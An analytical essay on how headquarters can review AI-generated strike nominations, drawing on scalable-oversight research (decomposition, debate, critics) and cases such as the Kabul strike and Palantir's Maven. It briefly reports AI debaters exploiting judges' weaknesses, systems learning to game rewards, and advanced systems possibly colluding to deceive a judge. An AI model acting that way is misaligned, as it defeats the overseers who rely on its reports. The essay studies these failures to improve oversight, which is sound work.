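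| Present use: the brigade still works there, and nobody uses any part of the building as a school, clinic or other protected place | An imagery analyst and someone who knows the town | Images from different days and hours, the no-strike list, and public maps and directories |
| Newest evidence: the latest evidence of use is recent enough for the command's rules | A clerk or a simple program | The date on which someone took each image or heard each message |
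| Civilian presence: the file gives the right number of people in and around the building at the planned time | An analyst who studies daily movement in the area | Images or video from the same hour and weekday |
| Expected harm: the likely harm to civilians is not excessive against the military advantage | A damage analyst for the estimate, then the commander with a lawyer | Data on the weapon and the building; no independent standard for "excessive" |

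The claims differ in what makes them hard to check. Anyone can check a date if the file gives the evidence's collection date as well as the date of the entry's last edit. To check the location, the analyst only needs access to the image. Checking identity takes specialist skill. Present use is partly a claim that something is absent, which is the hardest kind to confirm. Reviewers could in principle compare the estimate of expected harm with what happened after a strike, but no later observation can establish whether the harm was excessive.

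Splitting a nomination into claims lets a headquarters choose how to use its review time, but does not add to that time. A headquarters with 14.4 minutes for each nomination has an average of 2.4 minutes for each of six claims, and one with 2.9 minutes has about 29 seconds. A program can compare the dates, and an analyst who finds that the coordinates mark the wrong building can stop there, since the other five claims no longer matter. Two reviewers who disagree can also use the list to find the claim they disagree about. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI advisers.

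The order of the questions matters too. If one analyst confirms from an image that a building behind the pumping station looks like a workshop, and another confirms from the message that the brigade has a workshop near there, they may be talking about different buildings, and two true statements can then support a false conclusion. To prevent this, the second analyst should get the coordinates of the building in the image and answer whether the message refers to that building.

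### What six likely claims add up to

Suppose that each of the six claims is 97% likely to be true. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) If the claims are independent, so that an error in one says nothing about the others, the chance that all six are true is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83.

So the nomination is 83% likely to be right, although no single claim in it looks doubtful. About 167 of 1,000 nominations like this one would contain at least one false claim. For the whole nomination to be 97% likely to be right, a headquarters would need each claim to be about 99.5% likely to be true.

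The claims may well be related, and then 83% is no longer the right figure. Take 100 nominations in which each claim is false three times. If the errors never fall on the same nomination, they spoil 6 × 3 = 18 nominations and leave 82 correct. If all six errors always fall on the same three nominations, 97 remain correct. Whatever the relationship between the claims, the answer has to lie between those limits:

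1 − (6 × 0.03) = 0.82 ≤ P(all six are true) ≤ 0.97.

The figure for independent claims is close to the bottom of the range. If each claim is 97% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true goes up when errors tend to occur together. A reviewer who doesn't know how the claims are related can guarantee only that this chance is at least 82%.

A more careful method is to judge each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. For any two claims A and B,

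P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

The analyst who checks present use would then answer, "If this is the right building and the brigade did set up a workshop here, how likely is it that the brigade still uses it and nobody else does?" Ought's judges similarly assessed a claim on the assumption that the statements beneath it were true. Multiplying the answers gives the probability that all the claims are true, even if the claims are related, but only if analysts can answer such conditional questions accurately.

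The arithmetic also shows where extra checking would help most. Suppose that five of the claims are each 99% likely, given the ones before it, and that present use is 80% likely, given the rest. The whole nomination is then about 76% likely to be right. Making all five strong claims certain would raise that only to 80%, while raising present use to 95% would raise it to 90%. Reviewers under pressure may prefer to check claims they can settle quickly, such as the coordinates and the dates, but in this example most of the doubt is about present use.

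### When the second report is a copy

The reviewer also needs to know how strongly the evidence supports each claim, such as the claim that a building is a drone workshop. If analysts would expect one in five similar buildings to be a workshop before reading the reports, the odds are 1 to 4. A report's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the force would receive such a report about 50% of real workshops and 10% of other buildings, the ratio is 5. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the odds after the report are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

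The intercepted message and the informant's report each have a ratio of 5. If they are independent,

(1/4) × 5 × 5 = 6.25, or odds of 6.25 to 1, which is a probability of 86%.

Now suppose that the informant knew nothing about the building and merely repeated what he had heard from someone who had read the message. The second report would have arrived whether the building was a workshop or not, so its ratio is 1 and

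(1/4) × 5 × 1 = 1.25, or odds of 1.25 to 1, which is a probability of 56%.

On the screen, the two cases look the same. Both show two reports from different kinds of source that agree with each other.

The reviewer may not know whether the second report is a copy. Let *c* be the chance that it is, and suppose that a copy always repeats the first report while an independent report still appears for 50% of workshops and 10% of other buildings. Once the first report has arrived, the second has a likelihood ratio of

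(c + 0.5(1 − c)) / (c + 0.1(1 − c)).

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Its likelihood ratio | Probability that the building is a workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 86% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 78% |
| 20% | 2.1 | 73% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 63% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 56% |

A one-in-five chance of copying cuts the ratio by more than half, because copying could also explain why the reports agree. More reports increase the possible error. Five independent reports with a ratio of 5 would make the claim more than 99.8% likely, while one report and four copies would leave it at 56%.

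A shared source therefore has opposite effects in the two calculations. If the probabilities of the six claims are right, shared errors make it more likely that all six are true. But a reviewer who counts several reports from the same origin separately will set those probabilities too high. The 97% for identity, for example, may come from counting one message twice.

### Missing claims, hard claims and shared mistakes

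None of the six claims about the workshop states what the strike would achieve, even though the last one compares harm with military advantage. If the brigade plans to leave tomorrow, the claims about location, identity and present use could all be true even though destroying the building would gain nothing. American target development doctrine covers this question, so a staff that follows it ought to catch the omission. Other omissions, such as prisoners held in the basement, are harder to foresee.

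Checking the listed claims more thoroughly does not reveal a missing one. Suppose a nomination has six listed claims, each 97% likely to be true, and also depends on an unlisted seventh that holds in 90% of cases. If all seven are independent, the nomination is 75% likely to be right, but the reviewers will still calculate 83%.

In Christiano and colleagues' split of the transit problem, the person asks for a comparison of the designs' usefulness and cost, and also asks an open question about what risks or other problems each design might have. A headquarters could similarly give one reviewer the six claims and ask how the strike could be a mistake even if all of them are true. This reviewer needs broad experience more than access to the raw data. He or she may not think of the right problem, but the other reviewers, who each answer a narrow question, have little reason to look for it.

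Some parts of a nomination remain hard to judge no matter how finely reviewers split it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, discuss this problem in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider plans to have AI agents carry out alignment research, and whether anyone could rely on the agents' conclusion that a more advanced system is safe. They distinguish *crisp tasks*, for which experts can agree on the right answer, from *fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgement on others is systematically wrong.

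Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts of a hard fuzzy task will themselves be hard and fuzzy. For example, assessing a new AI system might require judging how relevant an experiment on a specially built model is to the system people will use. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake could invalidate the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but they leave open how far this is true in alignment research.

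The nomination of the workshop contains both crisp tasks, such as dating an image, and fuzzy ones, such as judging whether the harm would be excessive. Splitting that judgement into estimates of casualties and military advantage still leaves someone to weigh one against the other. Whether the brigade still uses the workshop falls in between, because the question has an answer but the signs are open to interpretation. A van outside at night, for example, might belong to the brigade or to a baker. Splitting does seem to help here, because a specialist can explain what the van suggests without also deciding whether to bomb the building, and the commander can see that the case depends on it.

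Bowkis and colleagues also argue that people may combine correct results wrongly. They imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that a new system is safe. If the papers are treated as independent, danger looks unlikely. But if all ten assume the same theory of how such systems behave and the theory is wrong, the error affects all of them. The overall assessment may then be far too confident, even if no paper's errors exceed the uncertainty it states. This is the same mistake as counting the copied report twice, on a larger scale. They say existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Their case is an argument rather than an experimental result, and they do not estimate how often the failure would occur.

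Shared assumptions are harder to find than shared sources. An analyst may trace the informant's report back to the message, but may not notice that the imagery analyst and the signals specialist both expect the brigade to put its workshops near water. In iterated amplification, copies of the system under training answer the smaller questions. Similarly, if a headquarters asked its targeting software to check the six claims behind its own nomination, the answers would not be independent checks, because they would come from the same data and the same model and could all contain the same mistake.

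Relationships between pieces of evidence are easier to follow when there is less evidence, so Bowkis and colleagues consider having an AI agent select a few key papers. The reviewers would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain statements depend on one another. A simpler version may be practical in targeting. Each claim could come with a note of where every report originated, and the reviewer could ask what single mistake would make two of the reports wrong. A mistake in the message would make both the message and the informant's report wrong, but the reviewer could see this only if somebody had recorded how the informant learned about the building.

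### How a structured method fared with intelligence analysts

Intelligence services have long taught their analysts a form of decomposition called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH). Analysts draw a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. In each cell, they rate how consistent the evidence is with the explanation. They then add up only the inconsistent ratings for each explanation and favour the one with the fewest. Supporters hope this will reduce *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs.

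Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a half-day of ACH training and told them to use the method. The other half could work as they liked and received the training only after the experiment.

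Everyone had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's population. The analysts also received 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and the percentage of each tribe that shared each characteristic. With 12 facts and four tribes, an ACH table has 48 cells. The correct choice was a tribe called the Conda, with a probability of 46%. Dhami and colleagues calculated this with Bayes's theorem, assuming that the 12 facts were independent, so their answer key avoids the problem of related evidence.

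| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each piece told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
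| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(Some totals in the last column are smaller because the researchers could not score every analyst on every measure.)

The trained analysts were more thorough with each piece of evidence, but they were hardly more accurate. They chose the correct tribe 36% of the time, compared with 33% for the others and 25% for random guessing. Much of the difficulty seems to have been in combining the evidence. ACH has no step for population shares, so a tribe with 45% of the population starts out as likely as one with 5%. This is like leaving out the 1 to 4 odds in the workshop example. Five of the 25 trained analysts followed the instruction to count only inconsistent evidence. Most also counted supporting evidence, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better strategy because it uses all the information.

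The experiment was too small to show that ACH makes no difference to accuracy. Its results are compatible with anything from ACH lowering accuracy by about 24 percentage points to raising it by about 29. Because so few people followed every step, the experiment also tested ACH as trained analysts use it rather than as its designers intended.

The method had little chance to help analysts think of missing hypotheses in this task, because the scenario named all four tribes and every untrained analyst listed them. A targeting analyst has to consider that a building might now be a school before adding that possibility to a table, and a method that prompted the analyst to list alternatives might help. Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do no better on real problems, where the evidence is less tidy and may be misleading. That seems plausible for the scoring, but we can't tell from their experiment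 whether ACH helps people think of alternatives.

In a later experiment, reported in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared ACH with another way of splitting up the judgement, which breaks Bayes's theorem into smaller steps. Neither method improved accuracy or helped participants deal with related evidence. Splitting up the judgement can therefore fail even without ACH's odd rule of ignoring supporting evidence. The trouble with related evidence is what Bowkis and colleagues would expect.

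Teaching analysts how to organise numbers produced a more encouraging result. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015), 43 analysts answered comparable sets of probability problems before and immediately after a short period of instruction. Their later answers were more consistent with one another and closer to what Bayes's theorem requires. Practice on the first set may explain part of the improvement, and the experiment did not show whether it lasted. Still, the result suggests that a headquarters should care about how its staff combine the claims as well as how it divides them. Specialists could estimate the separate probabilities and a program could multiply them, though none of these experiments tried that with nominations.

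### What targeting procedure already splits up

American procedure already divides target approval into several jobs. Vetting, validation, the damage estimate and the command's requirement for recent evidence would cover the workshop's location and identity, the date of the evidence and the expected harm reasonably well.

It is less clear who is responsible for checking how the building is being used now. The vetting agencies would consider current use as part of the building's function, but only if the commander asks for vetting. The no-strike list would include a clinic on the ground floor only if someone had reported it, and the damage analyst might leave the question to others. Each of these people could reasonably believe that someone else had confirmed that no part of the building was in protected use.

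The procedure also combines the parts without any calculation. A vetting agency examines nine elements of the folder but casts a single vote on the target. The agency may point out a weak element in its comments, but the commander can't tell from a plain vote to concur whether it was nearly certain about the building's function or merely saw no reason to object. The commander then weighs the votes, the legal advice and the damage estimate by judgement.

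The vetting agencies provide some protection against copied reports, because each compares the folder with intelligence it produces itself. A satellite image and an intercepted message are unlikely to contain the same mistake by accident. The protection is weaker if two agencies both rely on the informant, because both votes may then be based only on his account. The commander cannot tell from the number of votes whether this has happened.

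Agencies could instead vote on each claim separately and name the source behind each vote. If each nomination contained six claims, a routine batch of 20 candidates over ten working days would require 12 votes a day from each agency. At 5,000 nominations a day, each agency would have to cast 30,000 votes a day.

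## Having someone argue against the nomination

Even when reviewers split a nomination into separate claims, they mostly hear one side of the argument. The software proposes a target, selects the supporting evidence and shows them both. Oversight researchers call this *consultancy*, where one adviser argues for one answer and a judge accepts or rejects it. They use it as a baseline because it resembles the ordinary way of training AI systems on human feedback.

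An officer approving a queue of nominations can have less to go on than the judge in a laboratory consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' test of consultancy, the judge could question the adviser before deciding, but the artillery targeter in GZERO Media's account, who kept clicking "accept", could see little of why the machine had chosen each target. The officer is better off in one respect, because the experimenters made their adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas targeting software proposes only what it rates as a target. But a persuasive case for the wrong building is still hard to tell from one for the right building. A second adviser who argues against the nomination could point out what the software left out or misread.

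### Why refuting a lie should be easier than telling one

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. The two opposing advisers are equally capable AI systems that take turns making short statements and can respond to each other. A person or a weaker model then judges which system wins. If developers use debate for training, they reward the winner, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

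Suppose the question is whether the building behind the pumping station is a drone workshop. Adviser A says it is, because vans arrive at night. Adviser B replies that a bakery on the ground floor takes its deliveries at night. A answers that the vans carry long crates, and B points to an image of the drivers unloading sacks of flour. The judge doesn't need to read the whole file, because the dispute is now about what one image shows.

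The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Someone defending a false answer has to defend everything it depends on, while the opponent only has to find one false statement. If a nomination rests on six claims, each of those on six more, and each of those on another six, there are 216 basic statements. Full decomposition requires checking all of them. In a debate, the opponent picks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge follows three choices and checks a single statement.

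This saves a lot of work only if the opponent can find the false statement and the judge can recognise it as false. Jiang and colleagues point out that the 2018 paper left open whether people would understand the debates well enough to judge them.

### Arguments too long to refute, and judges with known weaknesses

An opponent may know that an answer is wrong without being able to find the mistake, which researchers call the *obfuscated arguments* problem. A dishonest debater presents a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it, possibly without knowing where, and the opponent can say only that there must be a flaw. The judge cannot distinguish this from a long, valid argument, so the opponent's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

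Suppose the case for a target has 200 steps and that, if the target is wrong, exactly one step is false. A critic has time to check ten steps, chosen at random, and recognises the false one if it is among them. The critic will find nothing in 95% of the wrong cases and in all of the correct ones, so finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, in favour of the target being correct. If the nomination was 80% likely to be right before the check, it is 81% likely to be right after the critic finds nothing.

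Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025 called prover-estimator debate. One debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is, so they can express doubt without locating the flaw. The method's guarantee is mathematical and depends on assumptions about the arguments. Targeting software can create a similar difficulty even when no one is dishonest. If a model computes a score from thousands of sensor readings, a critic may have good reason to doubt the score but no particular step to challenge.

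Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's predictable mistakes, a tactic researchers call *judge hacking*. If exact figures impress a judge, for example, debaters will supply them whether or not they matter. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested that a more diverse jury might reduce the risk.

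Carro and colleagues review training experiments with mixed results. In one, systems that learned by debating before a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In another, systems trained through debate gamed the reward less than systems given ordinary training on AI feedback.

### Human judges improved, and AI judges mostly did not

Early experiments suggested that debate helps when the judge lacks information. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. But when Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) gave debaters the whole text and hid it from the judge, debate beat consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) also found gains when weaker AI models judged debates between stronger ones, and the gains were larger when the debaters were more persuasive.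 Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same material as the debaters.

A debater who has seen a text hidden from the judge can quote the passage the judge needs. This is useful to an officer who lacks information, but it is partly a way of finding evidence, and it doesn't show that debate helps people evaluate evidence they already have.

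Carro and colleagues hid no text from the participants who acted as judges. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar subject and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Some participants then read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Others questioned a single adviser instead. The five human experiments involved 507 people.

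| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of a small group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The 507 people were divided among all the arrangements. The percentages for debate with one judge are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. A rise this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = 0.028). Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate.

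The result is encouraging but less secure than it first appears. Guessing between two statements gives 50%, and the debate group started well below that, so its score would have risen even if the debate had only prompted people to guess again. By itself, the group's final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. It is also only about nine percentage points above the final score for consultancy, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The evidence for debate is stronger if we include participants who read a debate before a group discussion, because 61.3% of the judgements in this larger pool were correct.

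After a debate, confidence helped predict whether a judgement was correct. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 were correct 75.0% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. An approver who acted on these alone would set aside nearly three-quarters of the cases and still be wrong about a quarter of the rest. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. On this evidence, a headquarters with several reviewers would do better to collect their votes separately than to hold a meeting.

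Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers first gave the judges true or false beliefs through prompts, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained seven and ten points, but most of the other judges did not improve significantly. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges already knew many of the relevant facts, so they learned less from the debates.

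Adding copies of the same AI judge did not help either. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. In three-judge panels made up of one model, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Forcing such panels to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those judges also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the mix of models may not explain the gain.

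These were simple factual disputes, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them. A reviewer who corrects a mistaken belief about aviation after reading 600 words may do worse when the image is ambiguous and an enemy is trying to deceive both advisers.

Debate also had the highest success rate of the four tasks that Engels and colleagues studied, but they calculated that 51.7%, and nobody has observed it directly. It rests on debates about common misconceptions, in which more capable judges did better but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judges. The pattern also appeared on two other sets of questions but not on a fourth. If this pattern holds more widely, improving the judge is worthwhile even when the advisers improve too. But Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters really oppose each other, and warn that advanced systems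 might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### A critic who is free to agree

Debate normally forces one side to defend a wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested an arrangement closer to a targeting review. One AI model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict.

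They measured the judge with macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge cannot do well by accepting everything. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models, though a simpler prompt reduced the gain to seven points for one of those three. In the other two combinations, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

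Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful combinations, it accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones at about the same rate. Consultancy had made the judge more likely to agree with the proposer whether or not the solution was right. The critic could give the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program failed.

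Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful combinations. When a critic was added, those judges checked the solution much less often and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. An officer might likewise write "critic raised no concerns" in the file and move on, in which case adding a critic would have made the review less careful.

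They also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that rebuttals made no measurable difference. This would help a headquarters with 14.4 minutes per nomination, because reading one objection takes much less time than following a debate. But five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and a judge can test an objection to a computer program far more easily than an objection about who uses a building.

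Advisers can also work together. Jiang and colleagues took 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong AI models had given different answers, one of them right. They had the models look for the source of their disagreement, and each model could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then judged the result.

| How the judge decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without advisers | 19.6% |
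| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After two advisers argued separately | 57.0% |
| After the advisers tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| By always following the better adviser (for comparison) | 64.6% |

Cooperation beat debate, which did no better than choosing between the two advisers at random. But a judge who knew which adviser was usually right on each set of questions, and always followed it, would have done slightly better than any of these methods. When the advisers agreed, the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, and so would rarely correct an error they shared. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. They assume that both advisers are trying to be accurate, and say that cooperation and debate are both vulnerable when one is not.

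### Red teams and the Kabul strike

Armed forces also assign people to disagree. A *devil's advocate* argues against a proposal regardless of what he or she privately thinks. A *red team* challenges another team's assessment or plan, sometimes from the enemy's point of view.

A devil's advocate objects to every nomination, so the fact that it objected is not evidence that the nomination is wrong, and the approver has to examine what the objection claims. If a red team is allowed to agree with a nomination, its decision to object is itself evidence, provided that it is more likely to object to a wrong nomination than to a correct one.

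In August 2021, a US drone crew followed a car in Kabul because they believed its driver was helping to prepare an attack for the Islamic State's Afghan branch. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed 10 civilians. The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* names this misidentification as the origin of later efforts to prevent civilian harm. The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the strike and attributed it partly to confirmation bias. He recommended that a strike cell, the small team that conducts such an operation, have people present whose job is to question its conclusions.

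Confirmation bias can build up quickly when a team watches someone for hours. Suppose the odds that a driver is an attacker are initially 1 to 4, and the team sees five ordinary things, such as the driver loading containers into his car. Each is only slightly more likely for an attacker than for an aid worker, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the observations are independent, the odds become

(1/4) × 1.2⁵ ≈ 0.62, or a probability of 38%.

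But if the team already believes the driver is an attacker, it may read each observation as twice as likely for an attacker. The same five observations then give

(1/4) × 2⁵ = 8, or a probability of 89%.

Suppose a strike cell bases a nomination on five observations from video. A red team watching the same video could ask what an aid worker's day would look like. If it would look much the same, the five observations are weak evidence, and the red team can point this out even if it saw nothing the strike cell missed.

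The Pentagon's later civilian-harm programme gave commanders another way to have a proposed target challenged. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed an action plan in 2022 to reduce the risk of civilian casualties. Specialist staff could map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who might be there and develop less dangerous ways to strike. Their reviews were not mandatory, although the Los Angeles Times reports that they had become routine before the Pentagon cut most of the staff. These specialists may have an advantage over a devil's advocate because they can bring information about civilians that the people who proposed the target never looked for.

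### How many of the objections would be right

A critic who objects to the right nominations may also object to many others. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 nominations, of which 20 are wrong. A critic catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones, so it produces

(20 × 0.80) + (980 × 0.10) = 16 + 98 = 114 flags.

Only 16 of the 114 flags, or 14%, are correct. The critic is much better than chance at telling correct nominations from wrong ones, but there are 49 correct nominations for every wrong one, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces more false flags than correct ones.

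| Wrong nominations per 1,000 | Correct nominations flagged by mistake | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 114 | 14% |
| 20 | 5% | 65 | 25% |
| 20 | 1% | about 26 | 62% |
| 100 | 10% | 170 | 47% |

The critic catches 80% of the wrong nominations in every row. Its flags are more reliable when it raises fewer false alarms or when more of the nominations are wrong. A headquarters therefore can't tell from the catch rate alone how useful a critic will be.

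At 14% the flags are still useful, because reviewers can use them to decide where to spend their time. With 14,400 minutes available for the 1,000 nominations, reviewers could spend an hour on each flagged nomination and still have about 8.5 minutes for each of the others. At 5,000 nominations with the same error rates, there would be 570 flags, and an hour on each would take 34,200 minutes, more than twice the total time available.

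If the headquarters refused every flagged nomination, four of the 886 it approved would still be wrong. The error rate would fall from 2% to about 0.45%, but the headquarters would also have refused 98 correct nominations. A command with plenty of other targets might accept that, while one under attack might not.

Reviewers may also stop taking the flags seriously, because about six in seven are false alarms. If reviewers dismiss half of the flags at random without checking them, about eight of the 16 errors the critic caught will go through, along with the four it missed. The critic would still catch 80% of the errors, but the review would prevent only about 40%. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce the false alarms, but the critic would probably miss more of the wrong nominations.

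### What Palantir added to Maven

After the Minab strike, Palantir added a critic of this kind to Maven, according to the Los Angeles Times. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that new functions re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

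That is nearly all the public information on how well the functions work. The report does not give the number of anomalies, how many were real errors, how many correct nominations the software flagged or how many wrong ones it missed. Sixteen correct flags would be impressive if there were 20 errors to find, but much less so if there were 200. The account comes from one unnamed person, and no independent test has confirmed it.

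The functions may also change what reviewers expect from the software. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before the strike, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. Now that Maven searches for some of these deficiencies, an officer has more reason to be reassured when it flags nothing. How reassured the officer should be depends on Maven's catch rate, which Palantir has not published.

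Palantir had already shown a different check, called Collateral Concern Check, in June 2025. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it searches an area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian buildings. The search always includes the no-strike list, and the user chooses the radius and any other data. Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the no-strike list can be out of date, and suggest adding sources such as phone locations, social media and recent photographs from aid organisations.

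This check covers civilians near the target, whereas the functions added after Minab re-examine the case for the target itself. Both depend on the data someone has connected to them. Widening the search radius will not reveal a school that is missing from every data set the user selects.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general interviewed for the same article, welcomes such tools but doubts that they would apply in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day, many of them military sites far from civilians. He may be right about a deeply buried command centre. But the campaign that included the Minab strike also hit more than 1,000 targets on its first day, and the people who approved the school as a target did not think it was among civilians. A command that runs the check only where it expects to find civilians would miss that kind of mistake.

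### A critic with the same data

A critic can find mistakes without any new data. It can notice that two reports contradict each other, that an image is older than the file implies, or that a vehicle has an innocent explanation. It can also ask why the file lacks evidence that should exist if the claim were true. For example, if a building has been a busy drone workshop for a year, the force might expect to have intercepted more than one message about it.

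The same critic cannot report a fact that is missing from the data, and it is unlikely to spot a false record that agrees with the rest of the file. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target in Minab. Comparing newer satellite images with older ones, or searching the internet, could have given them a reason to doubt it. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the tool containing the analyst's note was not connected to the official target database. A critic limited to that database would not have found the note, however well it reasoned.

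A critic's measured catch rate may therefore be misleading. Suppose 10 of the 20 wrong nominations have a contradiction in the file, while the other 10 look sound because the decisive fact is missing. If developers tested the critic only on files with contradictions and found it caught 80%, the headquarters might expect it to catch 16 of the 20, but it would catch about eight.

Adding a second critic may not help much either. If each critic independently misses 20% of the errors, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or fewer than one of the 20 wrong nominations. But if they use the same data and reason in the same way, they may miss the same four wrong nominations. Carro and colleagues' results with panels of identical AI judges suggest this is a realistic concern. Maven's new functions could have a similar weakness if they share the nominating software's records and models, but Palantir has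 not disclosed whether they do.

The critic's data may therefore matter as much as its model. A headquarters could give the critic sources that were not used in the nomination, such as recent commercial images, local business listings and the notes in unconnected intelligence tools. The Decoder reports a similar proposal for an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps, which would send discrepancies to a person. Public sources can be wrong, and an enemy could register a false school to protect a real depot, so a discrepancy should start an inquiry rather than settle it. But a map that labels the building a school gives the reviewer something definite to check, which rereading the same file might never do.

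## Spot-checking nominations and measuring the reviewers

A headquarters can use spot checks to estimate how many errors its software, critics and reviewers let through, and statistics to calculate how much a sample of a given size shows. The best-known military example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly authorised for wide use in 2023 after checking a sample of its output.

### What a clean sample can certify

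Suppose analysts pick 300 nominations at random from a queue, spend as long as they need on each and find no errors. The queue may still contain some. If a share *p* of the nominations is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no wrong ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, the chance of a clean sample is about 5%. If the analysts found no errors in 300 checks, they could therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3/*n*, so they would need about 3,000 clean checks to bring it down to 0.1%.

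The formula assumes that the analysts recognise every error they come across. If they recognise only a share *d*, the limit rises to about 3/(*dn*), so it doubles if they miss half of all errors.

| Nominations checked, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate if analysts catch every error | Upper limit if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
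| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

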